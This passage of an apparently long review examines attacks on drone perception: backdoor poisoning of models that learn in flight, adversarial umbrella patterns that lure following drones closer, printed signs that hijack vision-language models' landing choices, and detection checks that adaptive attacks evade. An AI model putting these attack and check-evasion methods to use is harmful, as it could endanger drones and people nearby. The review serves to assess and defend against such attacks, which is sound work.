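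Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, make a similar case for cyber-physical systems, where software monitors or controls physical equipment. They planted a backdoor in a model that detects attacks in network traffic. Their attacker controls some of the devices that supply the data and can see the model's loss on each example, which an attacker working only through sensors could not see. They argue that the backdoor persists because replay keeps retraining it, and because methods that protect important weights also protect the backdoor's weights. They measured how well the backdoor worked with different shares of poisoned data, but did not test whether it survived later updates.

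Measurements by Guo and colleagues partly contradict the idea that a planted association lasts. Ordinary backdoors faded under a training method that keeps the model's answers close to its earlier ones, and also under one that replays artificial imitations of old pictures. But neither method replays the poisoned pictures themselves, and the association seems most likely to last when those are replayed.

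A drone that retained its stored examples between flights would keep training on staged frames until it discarded them, even if the object was long gone.

### Size, position and angle

An association that survives still has to be triggered. Recent tests of triggering use object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a trigger works when it appears larger or smaller than it did in training. The detector was trained with a trigger 50 pixels wide, in pictures 640 pixels wide. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time at that size, but less than 10 per cent of the time at 10 pixels, which is roughly how wide the same object would look from five times as far away. At 100 pixels, equivalent to half the distance, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time.

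The trigger's position mattered even more. An older attack was trained with the trigger always in the top-left corner of the picture. With the trigger in that corner, the attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time, averaged over six attack goals. When the researchers moved the trigger across a grid covering the whole picture, the average fell to 21 per cent.

DETOUR avoids this problem by training on a mug photographed from several angles, at many sizes and positions. Its average success rate over the whole grid was 91 per cent, and 87 per cent with a somewhat larger trigger. Each placement used a randomly chosen view of the mug, so these averages don't separate the effects of position and angle.

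Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, but they pasted the mug into the test pictures digitally, so the results do not cover changing light or motion blur. The attacker also supplies the finished model and poisons 30 to 70 per cent of its training data. The results for the older attack are more informative about drones. If a drone always records a staged object from the same approach, it may learn an association that works only from that approach. The traffic-light network fooled by billboards tolerated a move of a few metres, but seeing an object from a new height or direction is a much larger change.

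### Tests on real video

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) filmed tests of a trigger based on the relative position of two ordinary objects, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. This relationship is meant to change less with light and viewpoint than a colour or a printed pattern does. The compromised detector either labels the person a stop sign or fails to detect them.

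Six of the nine videos varied the lighting from indoor light to strong sunlight and the distance from 1 to 17 metres, with the person turned in every direction. The attack succeeded in at least 95.7 per cent of the frames in each video. In the other three, the umbrella kept changing position, and average success was between 95 and 98 per cent. When the umbrella was outside the intended position, the detector still made errors in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of frames on average, and in 11 per cent in the worst case.

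These are the best results from real footage, but the sample is smaller than the frame count suggests. The 17,100 frames came from less than five minutes of phone video at 60 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The camera was also fixed while the person moved. A drone overhead would see mainly the top of the umbrella and little of the person.

Zhao and colleagues planted the backdoor by changing the labels of 1.5 per cent of the images in a large public dataset, without altering the images themselves. A sensor-only attacker can change the scene but not the labels. The attack might carry over if a drone's labelling rule made the same mistake every time two objects stood in a certain arrangement. Even then, the drone would learn from a few staged examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues' detector learned from 1,779 photographs of different people and umbrellas.

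### More poisoned data is not always enough

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested whether earlier attacks on detectors work as well as their inventors had reported. One common measure counts a success whenever the detector gives a marked object the attacker's label, even if it also reports the same object under the correct label. On photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger, one earlier attack made a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, give the false label 94 per cent of the time. But the detector also gave the correct label 99 per cent of the time, so a vehicle receiving both reports might still obey the sign.

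The paper's own attack, BadDet+, penalises the model during training whenever it correctly recognises a marked object, so the attacker must control the training process. The table compares BadDet+ with an attack that only poisons the data, by deleting the labels of marked objects so that the model learns to ignore them. The figures are the share of marked signs that each detector missed.

| Detector | Poisoned data only, digital trigger | Poisoned data only, real signs | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, real signs |
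|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

Every attack lost strength on real signs. Even BadDet+, with full control of training, dropped by between 13 and 34 percentage points.

Dunnett and colleagues then raised the share of poisoned data in the earlier attacks. In the attacks meant to make objects disappear, this either changed little or also damaged the detector's ordinary accuracy, which would make the attack easier to notice. The false-label attacks worked on DINO and YOLOv5 once more than half the data was poisoned, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported the correct label alongside the false one, even when every eligible image was poisoned. The difference probably arises because DINO and YOLOv5 match each object to a single prediction during training, while the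 other two allow several.

The paper concludes that data poisoning alone can't reliably make objects disappear, although its data-only attack hid 70 per cent of real signs from one detector, DINO. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a drone carries therefore can't predict whether poisoning will work, and staging more scenes may not remove that uncertainty.

One of the earlier attacks leaves every label correct, so it is the closest equivalent to a staged scene. It adds triggers to the background of training pictures, and the model learns to associate them with the absence of an object. The simulated obstacle-avoidance drone similarly associated its trigger with a clear path. In digital tests on everyday photographs, the attack hid 32 to 38 per cent of marked objects when the trigger's size varied with the object's. Training with triggers of many sizes raised this to between 55 and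 80 per cent. Dunnett and colleagues did not test this attack on real signs.

None of the three papers tested a camera on a moving drone. Motion blur could matter a great deal, because a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres during a 0.01-second exposure. If its camera points straight down, any detail on the ground smaller than that smears into its surroundings.

A planted trigger could work more reliably on a drone that learns in flight than on these detectors. Triggers probably lose some of their effect in the real world because the detectors were trained on images with the trigger pasted in and then tested on a physical object. A drone poisoned by a staged scene would have learned the trigger through its own camera, with the blur and lighting of a real flight. That could make the trigger more reliable under similar conditions, though no one has measured it.

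### A short mission and months of learning

The person-following nano-drone trains only once, early in a flight of a few minutes, so no later learning can overwrite the association. The light will hardly have changed since the drone recorded the trigger, and the surroundings are the same. The attacker therefore has almost no trouble making the association last, and triggering it is probably easier than in the published tests. The difficulty is getting enough staged frames into the short period when the drone collects its data.

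If a drone keeps updating its model until it lands, the attacker has more time, but the planted association can also fade somewhat. A few minutes of ordinary scenes may not be enough to remove a strong backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their compromised detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40 per cent of marked objects. The attacker in that study controlled the training, so a backdoor planted through the camera might fade sooner. Models that adapt without labels have recovered within about 100 ordinary images, but mostly from general damage rather than backdoors.

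A single staged scene is a much weaker threat to a model that learns for months and carries its weights from flight to flight. Thousands of later frames can weaken the association, and the trigger has to work in different seasons and from different directions of approach. A lower learning rate makes the model harder to poison but also slower to recover.

In the experiments on fading, all the poisoned data came in one phase of training, with none afterwards. A delivery drone that passes the same roof every day could encounter the staged scene on every flight, so its model might never train on clean data for long enough to erase the backdoor. Unless the drone stores the poisoned frames, the attacker would have to leave the scene in place or keep rebuilding it.

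## Misleading a drone whose model does not learn in flight

Nobody can poison a frozen model in flight, but an attacker can still mislead it with a staged scene, which is evasion.

Researchers have tried evasion on drones that anyone can buy, whereas the poisoned drones described so far flew in a simulator. The evasion trials show whether a printed object can fool a moving camera outdoors and whether anything else on the drone catches the mistake before the motors respond, but they can't show whether a drone would learn from a staged scene.

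### How a following drone judges distance

Many consumer drones can follow a person and film them from a steady distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, attacked this feature.

The user draws a box around the person on the controller's screen, and the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a network called a single-object tracker searches near the last box for whatever best matches the template, then returns a new box and a confidence score. The drone turns and moves to keep the box centred in the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size.

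The size of the box therefore stands in for distance. The geometry of a simple camera gives

p = f · s / d

where p is the height of the box in pixels, s is the real height of whatever is inside it, d is the distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The drone measures only p. Holding p constant keeps d constant as long as s stays the same, which it does while the box surrounds the same person.

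If the box settles on something smaller, p falls, just as it would if the person had walked away. The drone flies closer until p is back to its old value, which happens at

new distance = old distance × (new s / old s)

Suppose a drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant height in the image. The person opens an umbrella and points it at the drone, and a pattern printed on the umbrella makes the model draw the box around a patch only 0.6 metres high. The controller still works as designed, but the box is now too small, so it flies the drone forward until the box returns to its original height, which happens 4 metres from the person.

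The pattern must also get a high confidence score, because the controller ignores boxes with low scores. If the box stays on one patch at close range, the drone stops at the shorter distance. If the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, it never returns to its old size, and the drone keeps coming until it hits something. Xie and colleagues made patterns of both kinds.

(The paper defines the shrinkage as a ratio of areas but uses it as a ratio of lengths in its proof. By the geometry above, a box with half the area brings the drone about 29 per cent closer, not 50 per cent.)

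### Trials on three commercial drones

The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate against trackers whose workings the researchers knew fully, but the drone did not fly in that experiment. For safety, an operator carried it forwards until the box regained its original size. The researchers tested the patterns with the same person and in the same place as in the videos they had used to develop them. The runs began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so some started inside the 9 metres that counted as capture range.

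The collision results from the same experiment are more informative. The two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box caused a collision every time, and the other four never did, as the geometry predicts.

The flights with commercial drones are better evidence. The researchers knew nothing about the trackers inside these products, and flew each drone ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m (collision) |
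|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

A net gun reaches roughly 9 metres, and an earlier attack that shines light into a drone's cameras has a range of 6 metres. The 60 per cent for the Mini 4 Pro is therefore the share of flights in which the drone came close enough to catch, not the share in which someone caught it. The researchers also netted one in a demonstration. Six out of ten flights is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

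Two checks suggest that the pattern caused the approach. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the tracking box closing in on a small part of the umbrella while the drone descends at 2.5 metres per second and flies forwards at 5.

Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. It was one of those that hold the box on a fixed patch, which may partly explain why the Mini 4 Pro came closer without colliding. The Neo and the HoverAir started only 2 metres away, so even a modest pull at speed could carry them into the umbrella. Xie and colleagues suspect that these lighter drones also lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the state of the tracking.

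The patterns that keep shrinking the box were the most dangerous to the trackers they were made for, but the least effective against other trackers. In digital tests on those other trackers, they scored 4 per cent on average, compared with 13 per cent for the fixed patterns. The score averages success over a range of thresholds, many of them strict, so it understates the attack's success in flight. Changing both the person and the place also lowered the attack's score on the original trackers, from 54 to 34 per cent.

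These drones had no effective independent check on distance, so the controller turned a wrong bounding box into motor commands. The researchers tried software checks on recorded video, but these did not reliably catch attacks adapted to them. Poisoning research usually assumes that a false judgement by the perception model will move a real drone, and the flight results are the strongest evidence for that assumption.

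### Printed text and vision-language models

Researchers have begun to put vision-language models on drones. These models take pictures and a written instruction and produce text that conventional control software can carry out. They can handle situations nobody planned for, partly because they can read text in the images. This also means a sign in view of the camera can work like an instruction from the operator.

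In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated drone making an emergency landing. The model has to choose the safer of two roofs, one empty and one crowded with people. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. They can't see the model's weights, but they know the drone's task and written instructions and can try out signs on the model beforehand.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. They developed the signs on one set of pictures and tested them on both that set and another. They also printed signs for a small wheeled robot with another vehicle in its way, and counted a decision to drive on as a success.

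| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, pictures used to develop the sign | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Landing, new pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Wheeled robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Wheeled robot, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the crowded roof fairly often without any sign, so the attack added only about 30 percentage points on new pictures.

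The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reported 68.1 per cent for the landing test, which probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. The current version gives the 72.8 per cent in the table.

The Decoder's other landing figure, 92 per cent, does match the paper. It comes from a closed-loop simulation, in which the model's choice determined where the drone went. There was one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign. The scene differed from the one used for the lower figure, and the researchers replayed the same flight path each time, so the higher figure doesn't mean that flying makes a drone easier to fool.

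The models' written explanations give some idea of what goes wrong. GPT-4o's explanation noted that the robot could collide with something if it moved forwards, but still recommended moving forwards because the sign suggested it was safe. In the simulated flight, the model's answer gave the clear roof's lack of a sign as a reason not to choose it.

Simply holding up a sign often fails. In the landing test, well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o about a quarter of the time, and poorly chosen words in carefully chosen colours fooled it 6 per cent of the time. Meaningless patterns of the kind that fool ordinary image classifiers also did badly. Against a third model, a pattern covering 5.5 per cent of the picture succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and one covering 64 per cent succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. The weakness lies mostly in how the model handles text it can read.

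These experiments used no real drone, so CHAI is weaker evidence about drones than the umbrella flights. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026, and newer models may respond to signs differently.

### False positions and false distances

A drone also needs to know where it is. Indoors, where satellite navigation doesn't work, it can use visual mapping. The software picks out distinctive points in the picture, follows them from frame to frame, and builds a map of them while working out the drone's position. If all the points move down the picture, the camera is probably rising.

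In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) used a projector to mislead ORB-SLAM3, a widely used mapping program. They ran the program with a real, stationary camera aimed at a screen showing a moving pattern. In the tests where the program started up, its estimate of the camera's position had shifted by between 124 and 252 metres after 30 seconds. ORB-SLAM3 is conventional software, not a trained network, so this is evasion without a perception model in the usual sense.

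They then tried the attack on a simulated drone in a warehouse. The video made the estimated position drift upwards, and the controller corrected by flying the drone down. With the largest screen, 9 by 12 metres, the drone ended up about 70 metres too low in the simulation. Its planned height was 3 metres, so a real drone would have hit the floor long before the error grew that large.

The attack has severe practical limits. The attacker has to know the drone's route, and either the drone has to come within about a metre of the projection or the projection has to be very large. In the simulated camera tests, the effect weakened once the screen filled less than about half the camera's view. Ebine and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress and did not test a commercial drone, which might combine the camera with other sensors.

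Stereo cameras have a different weakness. They measure distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side, because a near object shifts more between the pictures than a far one:

distance = f · B / shift

Here B is the gap between the two lenses, and f and the shift are in pixels. To find the shift, the software searches the second picture for the place that best matches a point in the first. If the surface has a repeating pattern, several places match equally well.

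Suppose f is 700 pixels and the lenses are 10 centimetres apart. An object 7 metres away then shifts by 10 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels fit just as well, and the software might report 14 metres or 4.7 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which were vulnerable to this effect. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was, enough to trigger automatic braking in a car behind. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the effect can also occur without an attacker, for example at a striped fence. The announcement lists drones among the machines at risk but reports no test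 on one and gives no error rates.

The effect may not always occur. In the earlier *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern inside a limited patch changed the measured distance only from 7 metres to 7.1. The Florida researchers, however, found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Both findings could be correct, because some matching methods may use the area around a patch to choose the right shift.

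Stereo errors matter more if the drone also learns. In the simulated obstacle-avoidance mission by Huang and colleagues, a distance sensor supplied the labels for the camera model. If that sensor were a stereo camera facing a striped fence, it could label a blocked path as clear, and the camera model would train on the false label. The stripes would be evasion for the stereo camera and, if someone had put them there on purpose, poisoning for the camera model.

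### Trackers and maps that keep what they have seen

A drone whose model has fixed weights can still store other data in flight. A drone that follows a target stores a template of the target and the position of its last bounding box, and a mapping drone stores its map. An attacker who stages a scene to corrupt this data can cause errors even after the scene is gone.

The simplest case is an attack on the template. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) notes that a single-object tracker with a wrong template can't follow its target. *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (2020) tested a milder version that slightly altered the template in the first frame and left every later frame untouched. Tracking accuracy fell, but less than when the attack altered the later frames instead. Both papers concern changes to digital images. An attacker who can only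 influence what the sensors pick up would have to arrange the scene at the moment the user selects the target, which is a narrow opportunity. The umbrella attack doesn't change the template, so the tracker should in principle find the person again once the umbrella closes.

Some newer trackers follow many objects at once and store a description of each one's appearance and movement, which they update from frame to frame. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked this design in two ways in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*. One attack fills the tracker's limited slots with objects that don't exist, so it drops real ones. The other corrupts the stored descriptions, so the tracker no longer recognises an object it was following a moment earlier.

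The memory averages over several frames, which weakens a disturbance that lasts for only one, but each description builds on the previous one, so a strong enough error carries forward. Trackers that match objects afresh in each frame tend to recover sooner. On standard videos of pedestrians, the attacks in the worst cases made trackers confuse one person with another more than ten times as often as usual. The physical versions only simulated interference with the camera, and the optimisation used the tracker's internal state, which an attacker who can only reach the sensors can't see.

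A lasting switch has also happened on a real drone. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb the motion sensor that steadies a drone's camera. The camera moved slightly, the picture jumped, and the tracker switched to a second person standing near the first. A successful attack usually left the drone following the wrong person, but the researchers also counted losing the target altogether as a success. In simulation, 75 per cent of trials ended in a switch and another 19 per cent in a loss. On a commercial drone, the attack succeeded in 95.5 per cent of tests, counting bench and flight tests together.

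The main form of this attack requires a sound source and a motion sensor attached to the drone, so the attacker must have had physical access. A sensor-only attacker lacks that access, although the researchers also tested a version with weaker requirements. The attack still shows that a brief disturbance can redirect a drone for much longer than the disturbance lasts, without changing any of the model's weights.

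A drone that saves its map could likewise carry an error into its next flight. In the warehouse simulation, the mapping program lost its position after the drone passed the screen, because the real scene no longer matched the map it had built from the video.

These attacks do not change what a model has learned, so they are not poisoning in that sense. Like poisoning, they are hard to investigate because time passes between the cause and the error. They are easier to remedy, however, because an operator can select the target again or delete the map. A template is also easy to inspect because it is a picture, whereas nobody can see a planted association by reading a network's weights.

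### How evasion and poisoning differ

| | Evasion of a frozen model | Corrupted tracker or map | Poisoning of a model that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At the moment of the error | Earlier in the same tracking session, or while the drone builds the map | While the drone collects training data, and again later if the attack needs a trigger |
| How long the effect lasts | Usually while the object is in view | Until someone reselects the target or clears the map | Until later learning erases it or the drone reloads its original weights |
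| What the attacker must know | What the model already gets wrong | What the software stores and when it updates it | When the model learns and where its labels come from |
| What investigators can examine | The frames at the time of the error | The stored template, track or map, and earlier frames | The changed weights and the training frames, if they survive |

To evade a model, an attacker must find a mistake it already makes. This is easier when the model is frozen, because the attacker can buy the same drone, test patterns on it for months, and expect the target to react in the same way. An attacker may not even need the same drone. In the umbrella trials, a pattern developed on a publicly available tracker also worked on three products whose software the researchers had never seen. But most of the patterns failed on those products, so an attacker without a copy to test on could not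 rely on a pattern working.

An attacker who poisons a model doesn't have to rely on a mistake it already makes, because training can teach it to associate a meaning with an ordinary mark, as with the marked tanks. But practicing on a purchased copy is less useful, because the copy won't have learned what the target has.

A flaw in a frozen model also usually affects more drones than a poisoned association does. Every drone that carries the model has the flaw until the manufacturer releases a new version.

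After an evasion attack, the best evidence is the video. The attacker in the CHAI scenario can take the sign down, but any frame that the drone saved still shows it. But if the attack ends with the drone in a net, the attacker has the stored video, and the operator has only what the drone transmitted. Witnesses may not help much. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9 per cent picked out the patterned umbrella as suspicious from a set of nine.

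After poisoning, the video of the crash may show nothing unusual, and investigators need the training frames as well.

Evasion is simpler than poisoning for an attacker who wants to bring down a particular drone and can stand in front of it, and only evasion has worked on a commercial product. Poisoning can cause a failure at a time or place where the attacker has set nothing up. Turning off online learning would therefore prevent these delayed failures but leave the drone just as vulnerable to evasion attacks such as the umbrella.

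A tracker that learns in flight could be misled and poisoned at the same time. Some trackers do update their weights as they follow a target, although *Banshee* describes them as often too demanding to run on a drone. If such a tracker trained on its own boxes, every frame in which the box had shrunk onto the umbrella would teach it that this patch was the person. It might then keep looking for the patch after the umbrella had closed.

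## Checking sensor inputs before the model relies on them

Rejecting a misleading frame before the model uses it would prevent the frame from steering the drone or entering the training data. Most checks that researchers have developed look for contradictions, for example between two sensors or between an object's label and the way it moves. Others look for parts of an image that seem out of place or for odd vehicle behaviour.

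Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set it off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. The detection rate can drop sharply under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the check and designs around it.

### Outvoting false motion

Many drones use an optical-flow sensor, usually a small camera facing the ground, to hover in place. If the ground's texture shifts left between frames, the drone is probably drifting right, and the controller corrects for it. An attacker who makes the ground appear to move can therefore steer the drone. Davidson, Wu and colleagues did this to two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter, in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016).

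Their defence used RANSAC (random sample consensus), a standard way of fitting data that contains false points. Applied to optical flow, it works roughly like this:

1. Pick a few points in the picture at random and calculate the drone movement that would explain their shift.
2. Count how many of the other points agree with that movement.
3. Repeat many times and keep the movement with the most agreement.

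Suppose the sensor tracks 100 points, of which 70 stay still and 30 appear to move 10 pixels left. The average shift is 3 pixels, so a controller that uses the average would correct for drift that never happened. RANSAC gives a shift of zero, because that fits 70 of the points. But if the attacker can move 60 points, RANSAC gives the false 10-pixel shift and discards the 40 still points as errors. Davidson and colleagues also developed a weighted version, which they describe as more robust.

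Later defences also looked for agreement but compared different things, partly because comparing parts of a single camera's view cannot expose an attacker who fills most of it.

### Comparing the camera with another sensor

A range sensor could expose the printed umbrella that lures a following drone closer. If the pattern shrinks the tracking box to a third of its height when the drone is 12 metres away, the person seems to be 36 metres away, while a laser rangefinder would still measure about 12. A check could calculate

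r = | camera distance − rangefinder distance |

and raise an alarm whenever r is larger than the sensors' usual disagreement. If they normally agree to within 2 metres, a gap of 24 metres is obvious.

Inertial data, which records the drone's own motion, gives a weaker check than the rangefinder. If the pattern shrinks the box gradually enough, the drone can creep forward 8 metres while the box seems to stay the same size. The distance estimated from the camera stays at 12 metres, and the motion sensors correctly record 8 metres of forward flight. Both readings are consistent with a person who has walked 8 metres away. Only the rangefinder reading, now 4 metres, is inconsistent with the camera estimate.

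An attacker can also try to make the sensors agree on something false. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which deceives systems that combine a camera with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The attacker keeps the false lidar data consistent with the camera image. Its inventors tested the attack on eight models, five of which combined the two sensors. Gupta and Passerone also describe a printed pattern that hides a person from ordinary and infrared cameras at once.

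### Comparing an object's label with its movement

A rangefinder can't reveal that a model has mistaken a car for a person, because either could be 12 metres away. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, uses movement instead. For example, a "person" who stays in the middle of the road ahead of a car doing 40 miles an hour is probably another car. The paper's check, PercepGuard, takes the boxes that a detector draws around an object in successive frames. Each box consists of four numbers, two for its position and two for its height and width. A small recurrent network, which processes the boxes one at a time and retains information from earlier ones, uses these numbers to predict what kind of object it is. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

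PercepGuard had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on real driving footage. When the attacker had not planned for it, it caught almost all the simulated patterns that made the detector label a car as a person. An attacker who had planned for PercepGuard could also make the detector's box around the car tall and thin, like a person's. Its detection rate then fell to 86 per cent with the largest pattern, which was big enough to cover most of the cars in the footage.

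Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. They tested this version in the CARLA driving simulator and let the adaptive attacker falsify data from other sensors too.

| What the attacker falsifies | Speed data in the check | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | No (real footage) | 86% |
| Camera | Yes | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | Yes | 98% |
| Camera and the car's speed sensor | Yes | 85% |
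| All three | Yes | 73% |

Falsifying the lidar helped the attacker little, because the changing size of the box already indicates relative speed. The car's own speed mattered more, and an attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of the vehicle to falsify it. When the attacker controlled all the extra sensors, the check did worse than the version that used no speed data, although the two figures come from different datasets.

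The paper's headline result, 99 per cent detection with 5 per cent false alarms, also combines figures from different datasets. In the simulator, speed data raised detection to 99 per cent, but the false-alarm rate was about 8 per cent.

The stated delay is also optimistic. PercepGuard needs about five frames, which the paper converts to 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames a second. But the footage behind that result had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames might show too little movement to tell a person from a car.

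For road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a vehicle or projected images onto the vehicle from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including adaptive ones. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The calculated patterns in these tests were the same size as the smallest ones in the simulations, which PercepGuard had caught nearly every time, even when the attacker adapted.

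PercepGuard is itself a trained network, so domain shift affects it too. When the researchers trained it in the simulator and tested it on real footage, the false-alarm rate rose to 17 per cent. If a drone needs online learning because its surroundings are unfamiliar, its input check could have the same problem.

### Checking for the object's parts

A tracker can also go wrong while the label stays right, for instance when its box slides off a pedestrian and onto the empty road. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, look for the parts that the object should have:

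1. A pose-estimation network finds the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers.
2. VOGUES draws a box around each set of parts and measures its overlap with the tracker's boxes. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
3. Every tracker box must pair with exactly one set of parts, with an overlap above a threshold such as 0.5.
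4. If all of them pair up, a recurrent network checks that the parts move naturally from frame to frame.

Suppose a person's body parts fill a box 60 pixels wide and 180 high, and the tracker's box has shrunk to a 60-by-60-pixel square inside it. The overlap is 3,600 / 10,800, or 0.33, so VOGUES raises an alarm.

VOGUES detected 99.5 per cent of digital attacks and 93.9 per cent of physical ones when the attackers had not adapted to it. Its overall false-alarm rate was 3.3 per cent. It does not use more detailed image-analysis methods because most of them process fewer than 10 frames a second, and vehicles and surveillance cameras need 10 to 30.

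An adaptive attacker has to both move the tracker's box and produce a believable set of parts inside it. The adapted patterns that worked in digital tests failed in physical ones. It is unclear how much stronger a successful pattern would have to be, because the paper gives about 50 per cent in one place and 30 times in another, apparently relative to different earlier attacks.

*PhySense* (2025) combines several of these clues, including an object's physical features, behaviour and relation to nearby objects. It also tries to correct a wrong label, which would help a drone about to train on that label.

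### Three checks against the umbrella

Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, VOGUES and a third check, VisionGuard, against their umbrella attack, first with the original pattern and then with patterns adapted to the checks. To get past PercepGuard, they kept the false box at the proportions of a standing person. To get past VOGUES, they designed the pattern to fool an object detector and a pose estimator as well as the tracker, so that the umbrella seemed to contain a person in the same pose as before it opened.

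The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Check | Ordinary tracking | Harmless umbrella | Original pattern | Adapted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

Adapted patterns evaded PercepGuard almost completely. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for a harmless umbrella, so an operator couldn't tell the two apart. Results also varied by tracker, from 32 per cent for one adapted pattern to 78 per cent for another. VOGUES might still help an operator who is willing to have the drone keep its distance whenever someone opens an umbrella.

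Xie and colleagues tested a modified version of VOGUES, and the original might have done better. They trained their own network to check how parts move because the designers of VOGUES had not released theirs, and they also had to convert the system from tracking many objects to tracking one.

These rates appear to count frames or short stretches of video, since six test videos are too few to produce a rate of 0.7 per cent. If they count frames, even a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent would mean a false alarm about every 1.4 seconds at 20 frames a second, unless the alarms cluster. A drone would have to wait for several alarms close together before acting, which gives the attack more time to work.

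VisionGuard checks the drone's movement instead of the camera image. A statistical model forecasts the drone's speed from its recent speeds, and repeated large errors trigger an alarm. In a flight simulator, the umbrella attack triggered no alarm at any threshold the researchers tried, even though an ordinary flight triggered one at some of those thresholds. The attack shrinks the box around the tracked person gradually, so the drone moves as smoothly as if the person were walking away. The test covered only one attacked flight and one ordinary flight, each about 13 seconds long and in a straight line.

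The attack lost little effectiveness when adapted to evade PercepGuard or VOGUES. Its average score on recorded video was 54 per cent originally, 57 per cent with the PercepGuard adaptation and 48 per cent with the VOGUES adaptation. But Xie and colleagues knew the trackers' inner workings in these tests, and they did not try the adapted patterns on the commercial drones. It remains unclear whether someone could fool both a check and a tracker without access to either. None of the three checks used a rangefinder, although a comparison with rangefinder readings would be the hardest for this attack to pass.

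The researchers also considered methods that clean up the image instead of raising an alarm. They judged the one designed for trackers too slow for a drone because it repeats a long calculation on every frame.

### Screening training images for unusual patches

The checks described so far aim to catch evasion. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) wanted to find poisoned images before a military object detector trains on them. One threat they describe is much like a staged scene, with an enemy attaching patterns to buildings or vehicles that the defender is likely to record. But in their experiments they inserted the patterns digitally, and the attack they tested also changes the labels.

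AutoDetect relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds familiar things well and strange patterns badly. The check works as follows:

1. Rebuild the picture and measure the error at every pixel.
2. Slide a window 25 pixels wide and high across the picture, and average the error inside it at each position.
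3. Take the largest of these averages.
4. Reject the picture if that value is unusually high compared with errors from a small set of clean pictures.

Liezenga and colleagues report AutoDetect's performance as an AUROC score, which is the chance that the check rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on a collection of pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, and 0.97 on two standard photograph collections.

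Those scores are for a pattern 25 pixels wide in a picture 320 pixels wide, which exactly matches the window. On one of the standard collections, the researchers also varied the size of the pattern:

| Width of the pattern | AUROC with a 25-pixel window |
|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.50 |
| 15 pixels | 0.53 |
| 20 pixels | 0.80 |
| 25 pixels | 0.97 |
| 30 pixels | 0.94 |
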